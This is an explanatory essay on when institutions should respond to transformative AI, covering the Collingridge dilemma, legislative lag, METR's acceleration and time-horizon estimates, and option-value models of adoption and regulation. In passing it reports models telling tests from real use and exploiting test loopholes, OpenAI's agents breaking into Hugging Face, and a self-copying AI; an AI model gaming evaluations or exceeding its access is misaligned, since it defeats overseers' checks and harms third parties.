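# Early and late responses to transformative AI, and how interventions can backfire

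## What early, late and counterproductive responses mean

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Researchers disagree about whether or when it will arrive, but institutions have begun to respond. Legislatures have passed AI safety laws, the United States restricts exports of advanced chips, AI companies test their models for dangerous abilities, and campaigners call for a pause. Some critics of these efforts expect institutions to act only after AI has caused serious harm or irreversibly reshaped society. Others expect them to act on a poor understanding of the technology and make things worse. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "evidence dilemma". AI improves quickly while evidence about its effects comes slowly, so policymakers who act too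 early may entrench measures that do not work, and those who wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to harm.

### The technology

The definition of transformative AI comes from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, which adopted it in 2016 and found that most readers pictured something too small. To show the intended scale, Muehlhauser (2019) charted six measures of human power and well-being across recorded history in *What Open Philanthropy means by “transformative AI”*. On these charts, the change that followed the industrial revolution is far larger than the effects of the Black Death, the two world wars or the later waves of industrial change. AI that mattered only as much as electricity would therefore not meet the definition.

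Other writers use the term more loosely. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, collected four competing definitions and pointed out that a technology can also transform a single area of life, as nuclear weapons transformed war. They argue that all such cases involve "practically irreversible" change, meaning that no group, however motivated, could reverse it with the knowledge and resources it has. Irreversibility matters for timing because it sets the point after which a response can only adapt to a change.

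A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. This group keeps changing, so *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines frontier AI by capability and sets no fixed threshold for size or training. A fixed threshold is hard for lawmakers to set. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) gives the example of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, which would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million.

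Compute means the specialised chips, and the time on them, that developers need to train and run AI. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Compute accounts for much of that cost.

Automated AI research is the use of AI to do the work that produces the next, stronger AI. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides that work into coming up with ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. Automation can range from a model that suggests hypotheses to teams of artificial researchers that handle every stage. It matters because it could create a feedback loop, in which AI improves AI and the improved AI then does the same work better. Compute shortages and the difficulty of fitting AI into real workplaces could weaken the loop, though Chan and colleagues think at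 least some speed-up is plausible.

As of December 2026, that speed-up is under way. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined internal data at Anthropic, a leading AI company, for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities are advancing roughly twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI probably accounts for most of the gain. However, Anthropic does not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, comes close to replacing all of its research staff.

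### Who responds, and in what steps

A societal response is what governments, civil society, universities and AI companies do to limit AI's harms or adapt to it.

Only governments can force AI companies to act. They can require licenses, impose fines and bans, restrict exports, and make companies disclose what they know, either publicly or in confidence to an agency. AI companies usually see a new capability first and can respond within days by withholding a model, slowing its development or spending more on safeguards. But they cannot bind their rivals, which limits what they will promise. Anthropic's safety policy recommends strict measures for the whole industry but says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

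Universities develop methods for measuring AI's abilities and effects, and train many of the experts that governments and companies later hire. Civil society includes charities, unions, campaign groups and independent evaluators such as METR. These groups can investigate, publicise and press for action, but they often depend on others for information. METR saw a great deal of information inside Anthropic and could publish its broad conclusions, but the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could speed up competitors.

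Whoever responds has to go through four steps:

- **Noticing:** someone recognises that AI has changed, or is about to, in a way that calls for an answer.
- **Deciding:** someone with authority chooses what to do.
- **Building the means:** the institution hires staff, sets up tests and secures legal powers.
- **Enforcing:** the institution applies the measure and checks that people comply.

Economists divide the delay in a government's response to a recession in much the same way. The division is useful because a response can be early at one step and late at another, as with Anthropic's handling of its own acceleration. Its safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase. In August 2026 the company reported that the acceleration was below a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated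 R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the company's models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private figures, although most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the threshold had not yet been crossed. In November Anthropic acknowledged in its share prospectus that it had in the past failed to identify a significant acceleration until afterwards.

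So the company was late to notice but arguably early to decide. The policy lets Anthropic declare the threshold met when it expects a doubling, before observing one, and it did so on 10 November based on its forecasts for future models. Zinner defends the rule because by the time test results show faster progress, the research behind it is already over. The later steps lag behind the declaration. Anthropic plans to record all critical development activity and have AI search the records for suspicious behaviour by staff and AI systems, but when it declared the threshold met it was still "evaluating the implications".

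Governments can also stall between steps. The Biden administration proposed a rule requiring developers of the most advanced models to report their safety tests and security measures to the US Commerce Department. Winter and Bullock estimate that complying would have meant about five companies each sending an email every few months. The government dropped the proposal after President Trump revoked the order behind it, so an early decision never reached enforcement. Winter and Bullock also warn that building the capacity to respond takes years, since governments must recruit scarce experts, set up secure testing and draft flexible legal powers. An agency that starts this work only when the danger is plain may finish late even if it decides to act immediately.

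### Early and late

A response is early if it is in force before the harm or entrenchment its makers want to prevent, and late if it comes into force afterwards. This depends on the state of the technology, so the date alone doesn't show whether a response is early or late. Suppose a law takes effect in 2027 and bars companies from handing their AI research over to AI without an outside inspection. If AI stalls at its present level, the law is early, perhaps by decades. If a company had fully automated its research during 2026, the same law would be late, because the systems it covers would already be designing their successors.

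Anyone who calls a measure premature or overdue is therefore making a forecast, and such forecasts vary widely. Bengio and colleagues consider four scenarios for 2030 plausible: progress levels off, slows, continues at its recent rate or accelerates dramatically.

The point of no return can also come long before the harm is visible. Muehlhauser suggests that the eventual effects of the industrial revolution may have been almost guaranteed by 1810, when most of them still lay ahead. A reformer who waited until 1850 for clear evidence of steam power's effects on society could have been forty years late. Lock-in can also happen on a smaller scale. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone mention the QWERTY keyboard, which was patented for typewriters in 1878 and which most people still use.

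The same date can be early for one harm and late for another, depending on the order in which AI's effects arrive. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) sketches several possible orders. On one path, AI changes little until a breakthrough sets off a very rapid rise in capability. Preparing to automate safety research is then urgent, and most other preparation can wait. On another path, AI first speeds up the whole economy and puts large numbers of people out of work, while society learns by trial and error to live with AI agents of roughly human ability. Legal rules for those agents are then needed much sooner, as is a retraining programme, which could do little about the main danger on the breakthrough path.

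A measure can be early in this sense and still be a bad one. People who complain that a measure comes "too early" usually mean that its makers know too little to aim it well, and this can be true even of a measure that is in force in good time. The Collingridge dilemma is that a technology is easy to steer while its effects are unknown but hard to steer by the time they are known. Waiting has option value, which is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known.

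A late response is not necessarily better informed. Chan and colleagues expect that rapid progress could push decision-makers into hasty steps, such as restrictions on AI development that are too broad or unenforceable, though it could also spur attention and reform. Because late measures can also be badly designed, the risk of bad regulation is not in itself a reason to wait.

### When a measure has backfired

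A measure can work, reducing the danger with acceptable downsides. It can have no effect. It can reduce the danger but cause too much expense, delay or loss of benefits. Or it can backfire, making the danger it targets, or overall harm, greater than it would have been otherwise. In political arguments, people tend to confuse the last three outcomes, so they treat evidence that a law is expensive as evidence that it made people less safe.

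Whether an intervention backfired, or worked but did too much harm elsewhere, depends on which harms one counts. Winter and Bullock argue that heavy regulation of nuclear energy kept countries from replacing dirtier fuels, and that hundreds of thousands of people have probably died early from air pollution as a result. Someone who counts only reactor accidents could accept this and still conclude that the rules worked, though with terrible side effects, while someone who counts every death would say they backfired. An analyst can honestly reach either conclusion, provided they state which harms they count.

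Every such judgment also requires a comparison with what would otherwise have happened. The glossary of Bengio and colleagues applies this comparison to AI models, defining a model's "marginal risk" as the extent to which its release increases risk beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. The same test applies to a law or a pause, and an invented example shows how much the judgment can depend on it.

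A country starts to require a licence for training any frontier model. It had 40 serious AI incidents in the year before the law and has 60 in the year after. Each incident does about $100 million of damage, and licensing costs companies and the state $2 billion a year. A newspaper compares the two years and reports that the law has backfired. But AI grew more capable over those two years and more people used it, so the earlier year's count is a poor estimate of how many incidents the later year would have had without the law. Four other comparisons are possible, and each leads to its own conclusion about the law.

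| What would have happened without the licence | Incidents without it | Effect of the licence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies release stronger models with no extra tests | 100 | 40 fewer, saving $4 billion | It worked |
| Insurers insist on most of the same tests | 70 | 10 fewer, saving $1 billion | It worked at too high a price |
| Companies run exactly the same tests by choice | 60 | No change | It did nothing for safety |
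| Companies sign a stricter testing pact, which they dropped when the law set a lower standard | 45 | 15 more | It backfired |

Every row has the same 60 incidents. The dispute is entirely about how many there would have been that year without the law. Analysts can only estimate that number, from earlier trends or from similar countries that passed no such law. Both methods are weak for frontier AI, because the trend itself is changing and a handful of companies in very few countries build the leading models, so there are hardly any comparable countries.

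To judge whether a measure has backfired, we should compare it with no measure at all, not with the best one imaginable. A licence that prevents 40 incidents has not backfired, even if a well-run treaty would have prevented 50. Similarly, restricting AI in democracies does not backfire merely because research carries on in authoritarian states. Winter and Bullock raise this common objection when they doubt that such restrictions would lower the long-run chance of catastrophe. If foreign developers go on as before, the restriction has failed to reach them, but it may still reduce the danger at home. To show that it backfires, a critic needs further evidence, for instance that foreign developers speed up in response, or that a less careful one takes the lead and the added danger outweighs whatever the restriction prevents.

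## Why governments respond more slowly than AI changes

The Collingridge dilemma comes from David Collingridge's book *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Collingridge argued that early in a technology's life, nobody can show enough harm to justify interfering. By the time the harm is apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

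Predicting a technology's effects early and changing the technology later are difficult for the same reason. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that a young technology is still changing, and that its effects show only once companies have built it into products that people rely on. For example, people find out how cars affect a city only after the city has filled with them, and by then its suburbs, jobs and road budgets depend on driving.

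*Policy on the AI Exponential*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes the risk of regulating too early. In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic believed that future AI might help people make biological weapons, but it could not tell what form the risk would take or how best to test for it. A law written then could easily have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the real danger. Amodei now thinks the risks are clear enough for binding rules.

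Collingridge thought the dilemma could be escaped, and *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty* denies that it is a dilemma at all. Genus and Stirling list several remedies from his 1980 book, including keeping several technical options open, managing entrenchment and making experts less dogmatic. Collingridge also preferred many small units of production to a few very large ones that need specialised, expensive infrastructure, because small units are easier to change. Frontier AI, with a handful of developers and enormous data centres, looks much more like the large, inflexible kind.

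Response lag is the time between a change in AI and a working institutional answer to it. Technology Liberation Front (2018), a technology policy blog, uses the lag's common name, "the pacing problem", and treats it separately from the Collingridge dilemma, which is about knowledge and entrenchment. A parliament that could pass and enforce any law within a day would have almost no lag, but in a technology's early years it still wouldn't know which law to pass. Better research would help with that. It would do little for a parliament with perfect foresight and a five-year legislative process, which might act too late and would need a faster one.

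### Where the lag comes from

People misjudge exponential growth. A quantity that doubles at regular intervals looks small for a long time, then becomes large within a few more doublings. In early 2020 many governments treated COVID-19 as a minor problem because they had few confirmed cases. The epidemiologist Neil Ferguson later told British MPs that infections had been doubling every three to four days before the March lockdown, or roughly quadrupling each week, and that locking down a week earlier would have at least halved the death toll.

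The same error occurred with solar power over a longer period. Through the 2010s, the International Energy Agency's main scenarios repeatedly showed yearly solar installations levelling off, while actual installations kept climbing. The agency says in its defence that these scenarios work out the effects of existing policies and are not forecasts. Planners who used them as forecasts still expected far too little solar power.

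Specialists underestimate AI progress too. On 14 January 2026, the researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted the length of the software tasks that the best AI could complete about half the time by the end of the year. Length here means the time a human expert needs for the task. The best model then managed about five hours, and Cotra's central guess for December was 24 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026) recounts that less than two months later a new model had reached an estimated 12 hours, and the forecast already looked much too low. The 12-hour estimate was very uncertain, with a range from 5.3 to 66 hours. Mowshowitz notes that METR's own team did not expect to find a substantial acceleration at Anthropic either. Forecasts can also be too high, since exponential growth always ends at some point, and people who assume it will continue may prepare for changes that never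 happen.

Governments also lack information that companies have. For example, Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 put its acceleration below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." An official with only the public version would have missed that doubt. Mowshowitz adds that anyone looking only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace. The unreleased models made that argument untenable.

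Even published evidence can be too weak for a government to rely on. METR (2026) reviewed the claims about automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. The report relied on a small staff survey in which the company had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion because of later evidence from other sources. A legislator who trusted the report would therefore have reached the right conclusion without adequate evidence for it.

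Legislatures are slow by design. A US federal bill normally has to get through committees, pass both chambers and be signed by the president, and it can fail at any stage. Some of the delay also comes from governments' reluctance to regulate, which faster procedures would not fix. Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* argues that most states worry more about regulating AI too much than too little, because they fear driving innovation abroad.

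Finally, governments need AI experts, but most work outside government. Just Security reports that universities released most machine-learning models in 2014, but in 2022 industry released all but three of the dozens of significant ones. About 70 per cent of new AI PhDs now go into industry, up from around 20 per cent two decades earlier. A new regulator has to recruit from the companies it will oversee or spend years training its own staff.

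### The record from 2023 to December 2026

American states have moved faster than Congress. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and signed a narrower bill, SB 53, a year later. New York and Illinois followed.

| Law | Signed | In force | Main duties for large developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | September 2025 | January 2026 | Publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
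| RAISE Act, New York | December 2025 | January 2027 | Publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| SB 315, Illinois | July 2026 | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus independent audits every year from 2028 |

The trade publication The Paypers sets out these duties in *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and the law firm Morrison Foerster describes the Illinois audits in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). SB 53 went from introduction to enforcement in about a year, which is quick for any legislature. But the states moved quickly partly by requiring less of companies. These laws mostly make companies disclose what they do, and let them decide whether a model is safe enough to release.

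Congress has produced no comparable law. In September 2023, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal published a framework for licensing advanced AI. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that three years later they were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). The FRONTIER Act did develop quickly. Its sponsors introduced it on 23 July with rules on audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

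*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals that Congress had before it by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

- **The FRONTIER Act**, since revised, sets no binding federal safety standards.
- **The MONITOR Act** would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
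- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the regulator limit how fast capabilities grow. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three, and think its biggest problem is time. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months.

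The executive branch can act sooner. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. They also say the MONITOR Act would in effect put the administration's current approach to releases into law. But the US still has no statute that spells out these powers and their limits, so a new president could drop the current measures.

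### How far AI moves while a law takes effect

METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. The estimate took a small team 11 weeks, between August and October 2026. The team examined test results for released and unreleased models, computing power, staffing figures, staff surveys and interviews with about 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). It was confident that growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

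The figure of two is uncertain. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Epoch AI, a research institute, also found acceleration on some measures, but mainly in programming and mathematics, where developers can train models intensively because a computer can check the answers. Still, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year.

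Another METR measure, the "time horizon", can be used to compare the pace of AI with the pace of law. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with 50 per cent probability. When METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure, the horizon was doubling about every seven months. *METR Time Horizons* put the doubling time for more recent models at about three and a half months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) puts it at four months, and reports that METR's November update found some capabilities still growing exponentially.

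If a law takes *T* months and the horizon doubles every *d* months, the horizon grows in that time by a factor of 2 to the power *T*/*d*. With a doubling time of four months, the horizon would double 18/4 = 4.5 times during the SAFE AI Act's 18-month wait, growing by a factor of about 23. The table applies the same calculation to other intervals and adds the old seven-month rate as a cautious alternative. Its last row assumes that Congress would need a year to pass the draft.

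| Interval | Months | Doublings at 4 months each | Growth in task length | Growth at 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, introduction to enforcement | 12 | 3 | 8 times | 3 times |
| RAISE Act, introduction to enforcement | 22 | 5.5 | 45 times | 9 times |
| SAFE AI Act, enactment to main measures | 18 | 4.5 | 23 times | 6 times |
| SAFE AI Act, draft to main measures | 30 | 7.5 | 180 times | 20 times |

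Suppose the best model can handle a 12-hour task on the day the SAFE AI Act passes, and most of the law applies 18 months later. If the length of task that models can handle doubled every four months, it would reach about 270 hours by then, or nearly seven working weeks. If AI's contribution to research halved the doubling time again, to two months, task length would double nine times over the same period, reaching about 500 times its starting level.

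The doubling time is much more certain than the time horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the human testers needed, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. A 10 per cent error in the doubling time would put the 23-fold growth somewhere between 17-fold and 32-fold. A plausible systematic error in the human times would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

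A doubling is harder to interpret. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that the step from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. So a model with a horizon 23 times longer isn't 23 times as capable, let alone 23 times as dangerous. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn, in the full title of METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, METR's staff considered none of the results useful. The calculation therefore can't predict how AI will affect society by a given date, but it does show that the people who draft a law can't expect the models they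 know to be the ones it regulates. Even if task length doubled only every seven months, the old rate, it would grow sixfold before most of the SAFE AI Act took effect.

### Whether the lag does harm

Slow decision-making helps protect people from abuses of government power. Amodei, who wants faster action, accepts that governments have "grave powers" which they usually shouldn't use hastily. A president could use a power to block AI models to punish a critic or favour a friendly company, and long debate gives opponents a chance to notice. Companies' requests for quick regulation also warrant suspicion. Just Security suggests that the largest companies make them partly because they hope the rules will raise their competitors' costs.

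But slow legislatures are also slow to repair or repeal bad laws. And when Congress does nothing, an impatient executive may act alone, with fewer of the checks that make slowness valuable. This seems to be happening in the United States, where the administration is already influencing AI releases while Congress is still discussing who should have that power. The argument that slowness is protective is therefore strongest against sweeping, permanent powers. It gives little reason to delay hiring experts or limiting the powers officials already use.

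Another objection is that the law has not fallen behind. Fraud committed with a chatbot is still fraud, and rules on negligence, discrimination and data protection don't depend on how capable a machine is. Just Security says that "most laws can govern most AI use cases most of the time." This is a good reason to doubt that every new AI product needs a new statute.

Existing law is weaker where an AI system acts in ways that nobody intended. Hacking was a crime when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, but hacking laws generally require that a person intended it. The SAFE AI Act would fill that gap by making developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Existing law also does little about dangers still building up inside a company. A developer that hands most of its research over to AI may injure nobody and break no contract,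 so a court would have no case to hear.

Some people expect slow adoption to limit how fast AI changes society. American factories took about four decades to reorganise around electric motors after the first power stations opened, and AI may also spread through hospitals, schools and offices much more slowly than its results on laboratory tests improve. When METR introduced its time-horizon measure in 2025, it noted that models which did well on many tests still couldn't reliably do the work of a remote assistant. If the harm comes from widespread use, as with job losses, governments may have years to respond after a capability first appears.

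How much time governments have to respond depends on the harm in question. Some products spread quickly, as ChatGPT did when it reached a hundred million users within two months. Other dangers require hardly any adoption. A single group could misuse a model to attack a power grid, and automated AI research requires only that developers use their own products, which they have done readily. Amodei says that in four years AI went from hardly being able to program to writing most of the software at the leading developers. A legislature may therefore have time to deal with AI's effects on ordinary workplaces but very little to deal with its use inside the companies that build it.

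## When waiting for evidence pays and when it costs too much

A government that reacts slowly ends up waiting even if it didn't mean to, but waiting is sometimes the right choice because keeping a choice open has value, which economists call option value. For example, a company that could build a factory this year or next may do better to wait, even if the factory looks profitable today, because next year's prices might show that it would lose money. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of how companies adopt AI, gives the standard conclusion of research on option value, that a firm should generally want more than a positive expected profit before making an irreversible investment with an uncertain payoff. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher reached a similar result for environmental decisions in 1974. According to *Metis AI* (2026), ordinary cost-benefit analysis undervalues this flexibility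 because it treats the decision as a single calculation, when the decision-maker could choose later with better information.

Both sides of the dispute over AI regulation use this reasoning. They disagree about which step is hard to undo.

In *The Value of Waiting*, Rinehart (2025) argues that regulators hold a "regulatory real option", meaning that they can act now or keep their authority in reserve. Passing a law uses up that option, so when technology gets ahead of the law, he thinks lawmakers should often wait to see where problems arise. He adds that the United States would still have some protection in the meantime from more than 500 existing federal regulations, standards and other documents relevant to AI, and from its powers to protect consumers and recall products.

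Advocates of caution apply the same idea to the technology. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) gives the example of chatbots in secondary schools. Once schools depend on them, removing them may be impossible, even if it becomes clear that they harm learning.

### A worked example

Suppose a technology can run for two periods. If it is benign, it yields 10 in each period. If it is harmful, it does 100 of damage once, and people then stop using it. The probability that it is harmful is *p*, and waiting for one period reveals which kind it is.

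- **Deploying now** is worth 20(1 − *p*) − 100*p* on average.
- **Waiting** is worth 10(1 − *p*), because society gives up the first period's benefit but then deploys the technology only if it is benign.

Deploying now is better than waiting when 10(1 − *p*) is greater than 100*p*, that is, when *p* is below 1 in 11, or about 9 per cent. An analyst who only asked whether deploying now was better than never deploying would approve it whenever *p* was below 1 in 6, or about 17 per cent. Between these two figures, the technology passes an ordinary cost-benefit test, but society should still wait. At a 10 per cent chance of harm, for instance, deploying now is worth 8 and waiting is worth 9.

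The same calculation applies to a law. If a permanent law would save 10 a period when the danger is real, and do 100 of damage to a useful industry when it isn't, then legislators should pass it immediately only if the chance that the danger isn't real is below 1 in 11. Option value therefore favours neither side. The better choice depends on which mistake would be harder to reverse, and that differs from one law or AI system to another.

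If waiting reveals nothing, a society facing a 10 per cent chance of harm reaches the second period with the same odds and only one period of benefit left. Deploying then would lose 1 on average, so society would never deploy, and waiting is worth nothing. Deploying now is still worth 8. In this version, waiting is never the best choice. Society should deploy at once if the chance of harm is below 1 in 6 and never deploy if it is higher.

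Real tests fall between these extremes. Suppose a period of testing sometimes exposes a harmful technology and never raises a false alarm. The best choice then depends on how often testing exposes the harmful technology.

| Chance that testing exposes a harmful technology | Deploy now if the chance of harm is | Wait and test if it is | Never deploy if it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | below 9% | above 9% | – |
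| 80% | below 11% | 11% to 33% | above 33% |
| 60% | below 14% | 14% to 20% | above 20% |
| 50% or less | below 17% | – | above 17% |

With these numbers, a test that misses half of all harmful technologies isn't worth waiting for. Bengio and colleagues report that reliable testing of AI before release has become harder, because models more often distinguish a test from real use, and they exploit loopholes in the tests. Anyone who wants to delay a release for test results should therefore explain why those results would be informative. But poor tests don't make deployment safe either. If the chance of harm is 25 per cent, society has reason to wait for a good test, but if only a poor one is available, it has reason to abandon the technology.

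Small trials are another way to learn. Suppose that waiting provides no evidence, but a trial at a tenth of full scale gains 1 if the technology is benign, loses 10 if it is harmful, and reveals which it is. At a 20 per cent chance of harm, immediate full deployment would lose 4 on average, while a trial followed by full deployment of a benign technology would gain 6.8. This assumes that a small trial does little damage. An AI system that could copy itself to other computers might do the full 100 of damage from a single laboratory, and the trial would then lose 11.2 on average.

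Rinehart's argument also depends on whether regulators have the option he describes. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* warns that a chance to decide later counts as a real option only if the decision-maker has a credible right to act, a limited downside and a meaningful decision still to make. Congress has the legal right to regulate frontier AI at any time, but it has discussed licences since 2023 without passing a law, so it may be unable to act when it needs to. Rinehart replies to people worried about human extinction that "detection is more important than prevention". But most of the powers he lists apply only after a product has reached the public, so they would do little to detect a danger inside a company. He also accepts that waiting burdens companies, because the regulator's flexibility leaves them uncertain about future rules.

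### Learning as time passes

Acemoglu and Lensman built a model of an economy that can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster but may have disastrous uses. If a disaster happens, every sector using the new technology suffers damage in proportion to how capable the technology has become, and some sectors can't switch back. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that there won't be one.

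Acemoglu and Lensman found that society should adopt a transformative technology gradually, starting in the sectors where it could do the least damage and speeding up as confidence grows. Unregulated companies adopt it too quickly because they pay for only part of the damage. They may even adopt it in the wrong order, as when a social media platform profits from disinformation that harms democracy. A regulator can improve on this by letting low-risk sectors decide when to adopt the technology and keeping it out of high-risk sectors until a set date.

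More surprisingly, the model implies that when the possible damage is large, a technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly. Faster improvement makes a disaster worse and puts more of the benefits in the distant future, where a short delay hardly affects them. In one numerical example, people discount the future at 4 per cent a year. If the technology's output grows at 3.8 per cent a year, the first ten years provide only about 2 per cent of its total discounted value, compared with about 13 per cent if output grows at 2.6 per cent. When the possible damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster improvement instead favours faster adoption.

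In the example, the initial chance that a disaster is coming is 20 per cent, and if one is coming, it is expected after 20 years. Half of the affected sectors couldn't switch back. Full adoption then takes about 40 years for the slower-growing technology and almost 60 for the faster-growing one. Learning is slow with these figures, since after 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one is still coming has fallen only to about 8 per cent.

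This example doesn't justify spreading AI adoption over half a century. Its new technology starts out no better than the old one, so early delay sacrifices almost no benefit, and after ten years the slower-growing version is only about 6 per cent better. A technology that was already much more useful would be worth adopting sooner. The model also covers adoption but not development, so it doesn't apply to a company that releases no new products while its AI designs a successor.

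The most important assumption is that people learn at the same rate however little they use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend it by arguing that people can often recognise misuse before a technology is widespread, but they accept that people might learn something from early use.

### Learning through use

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) changes that assumption. In its two-period model, people can discover AI's harms only by using it, and wider adoption in the first period makes them more likely to discover any harm. If they can then withdraw the technology, the need to learn is a reason to adopt it faster.

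The earlier example shows why. A planner who considered only one period would deploy the technology if the chance of harm was below 1 in 11. Once use reveals whether the technology is harmful, the threshold rises to 1 in 6. At a 12 per cent chance of harm, the first period loses 3.2 on average, but it tells the planner whether to continue, and that makes the second period worth 8.8. (Gans's draft prints the general formula for this threshold with a sign error. The figure of 1 in 6 follows from the payoffs he gives.)

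The result changes if nobody can withdraw the technology. The chance to learn from use can then lower or raise initial adoption, depending on how likely harm is. Suppose a harmful technology does damage in both periods, in proportion to the share of the economy that adopted it. At an 8 per cent chance of harm, a planner who expected to learn nothing would adopt it everywhere. By Gans's equations, a planner who could learn from use would start with about 58 per cent of the economy. At a 10 per cent chance, a planner who couldn't learn would reject the technology, while a planner who could learn would start with 45 per cent and expand if no harm appeared.

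Gans compares this with "lab learning", his name for the kind of learning that Acemoglu and Lensman assume. The table shows whether each kind changes how fast society should adopt AI at first, and in which direction, compared with no learning.

| | AI that people can withdraw | AI that people cannot withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| **Learning through use** | Faster | Slower for optimists, faster for some pessimists |
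| **Learning in the lab** | No change | Slower for optimists, no change for pessimists |

So the two models differ largely in their factual assumptions. Laboratory tests work well for a medicine because it acts on the body in much the same way in a trial as in ordinary life. Gans thinks they work less well when people change their behaviour in response to a technology. A test could show that a chatbot writes good essays, but only use in schools would show whether students lose motivation or find new ways to learn.

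His model fits harms that appear quickly and that people can stop. His examples are job losses, misinformation and weaker cybersecurity, which he considers similar to the harms of earlier information technology. The model fits poorly when harm stays hidden for years, because an early period without visible harm is then weak evidence of safety. It also doesn't justify causing a catastrophe in order to learn about it.

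For many uses of AI, trials are a reasonable compromise. *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024) recommends small experiments over a pause, so that people find harms while they can still limit the damage. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) proposes that a regulator first decide whether a developer may release a system at once or must try it in a restricted setting. After a trial, the regulator would approve or withdraw the system based on the results. The paper shows that a tax on expected harm would do worse, because developers disagree about the risks and a regulator can't observe what each of them believes.

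### A speed limit that moves with the evidence

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines the two kinds of learning. In its model, a company decides how far to scale up a technology at each date and can't scale back down. The company learns both by scaling up and by waiting, and it knows at least as much as the regulator. It is also more willing to take risks than society is, either because others bear part of the harm or because it keeps an outsized share of the gains.

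The regulator doesn't know what the company has learned or exactly how much risk it will accept. It could impose a tax, a permanent ceiling or a more complicated scheme. Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the policy that gives society the best outcome in the worst case, considering every way the company might learn and every level of risk it might accept.

The answer is an adaptive speed limit. At each date, the regulator works out how far it would scale the technology if it were in charge, given only the information it has. It forbids the company from going further and charges nothing below that level. The regulator updates the limit as evidence arrives, so it can stop growth after bad news or allow a great deal of it after good news.

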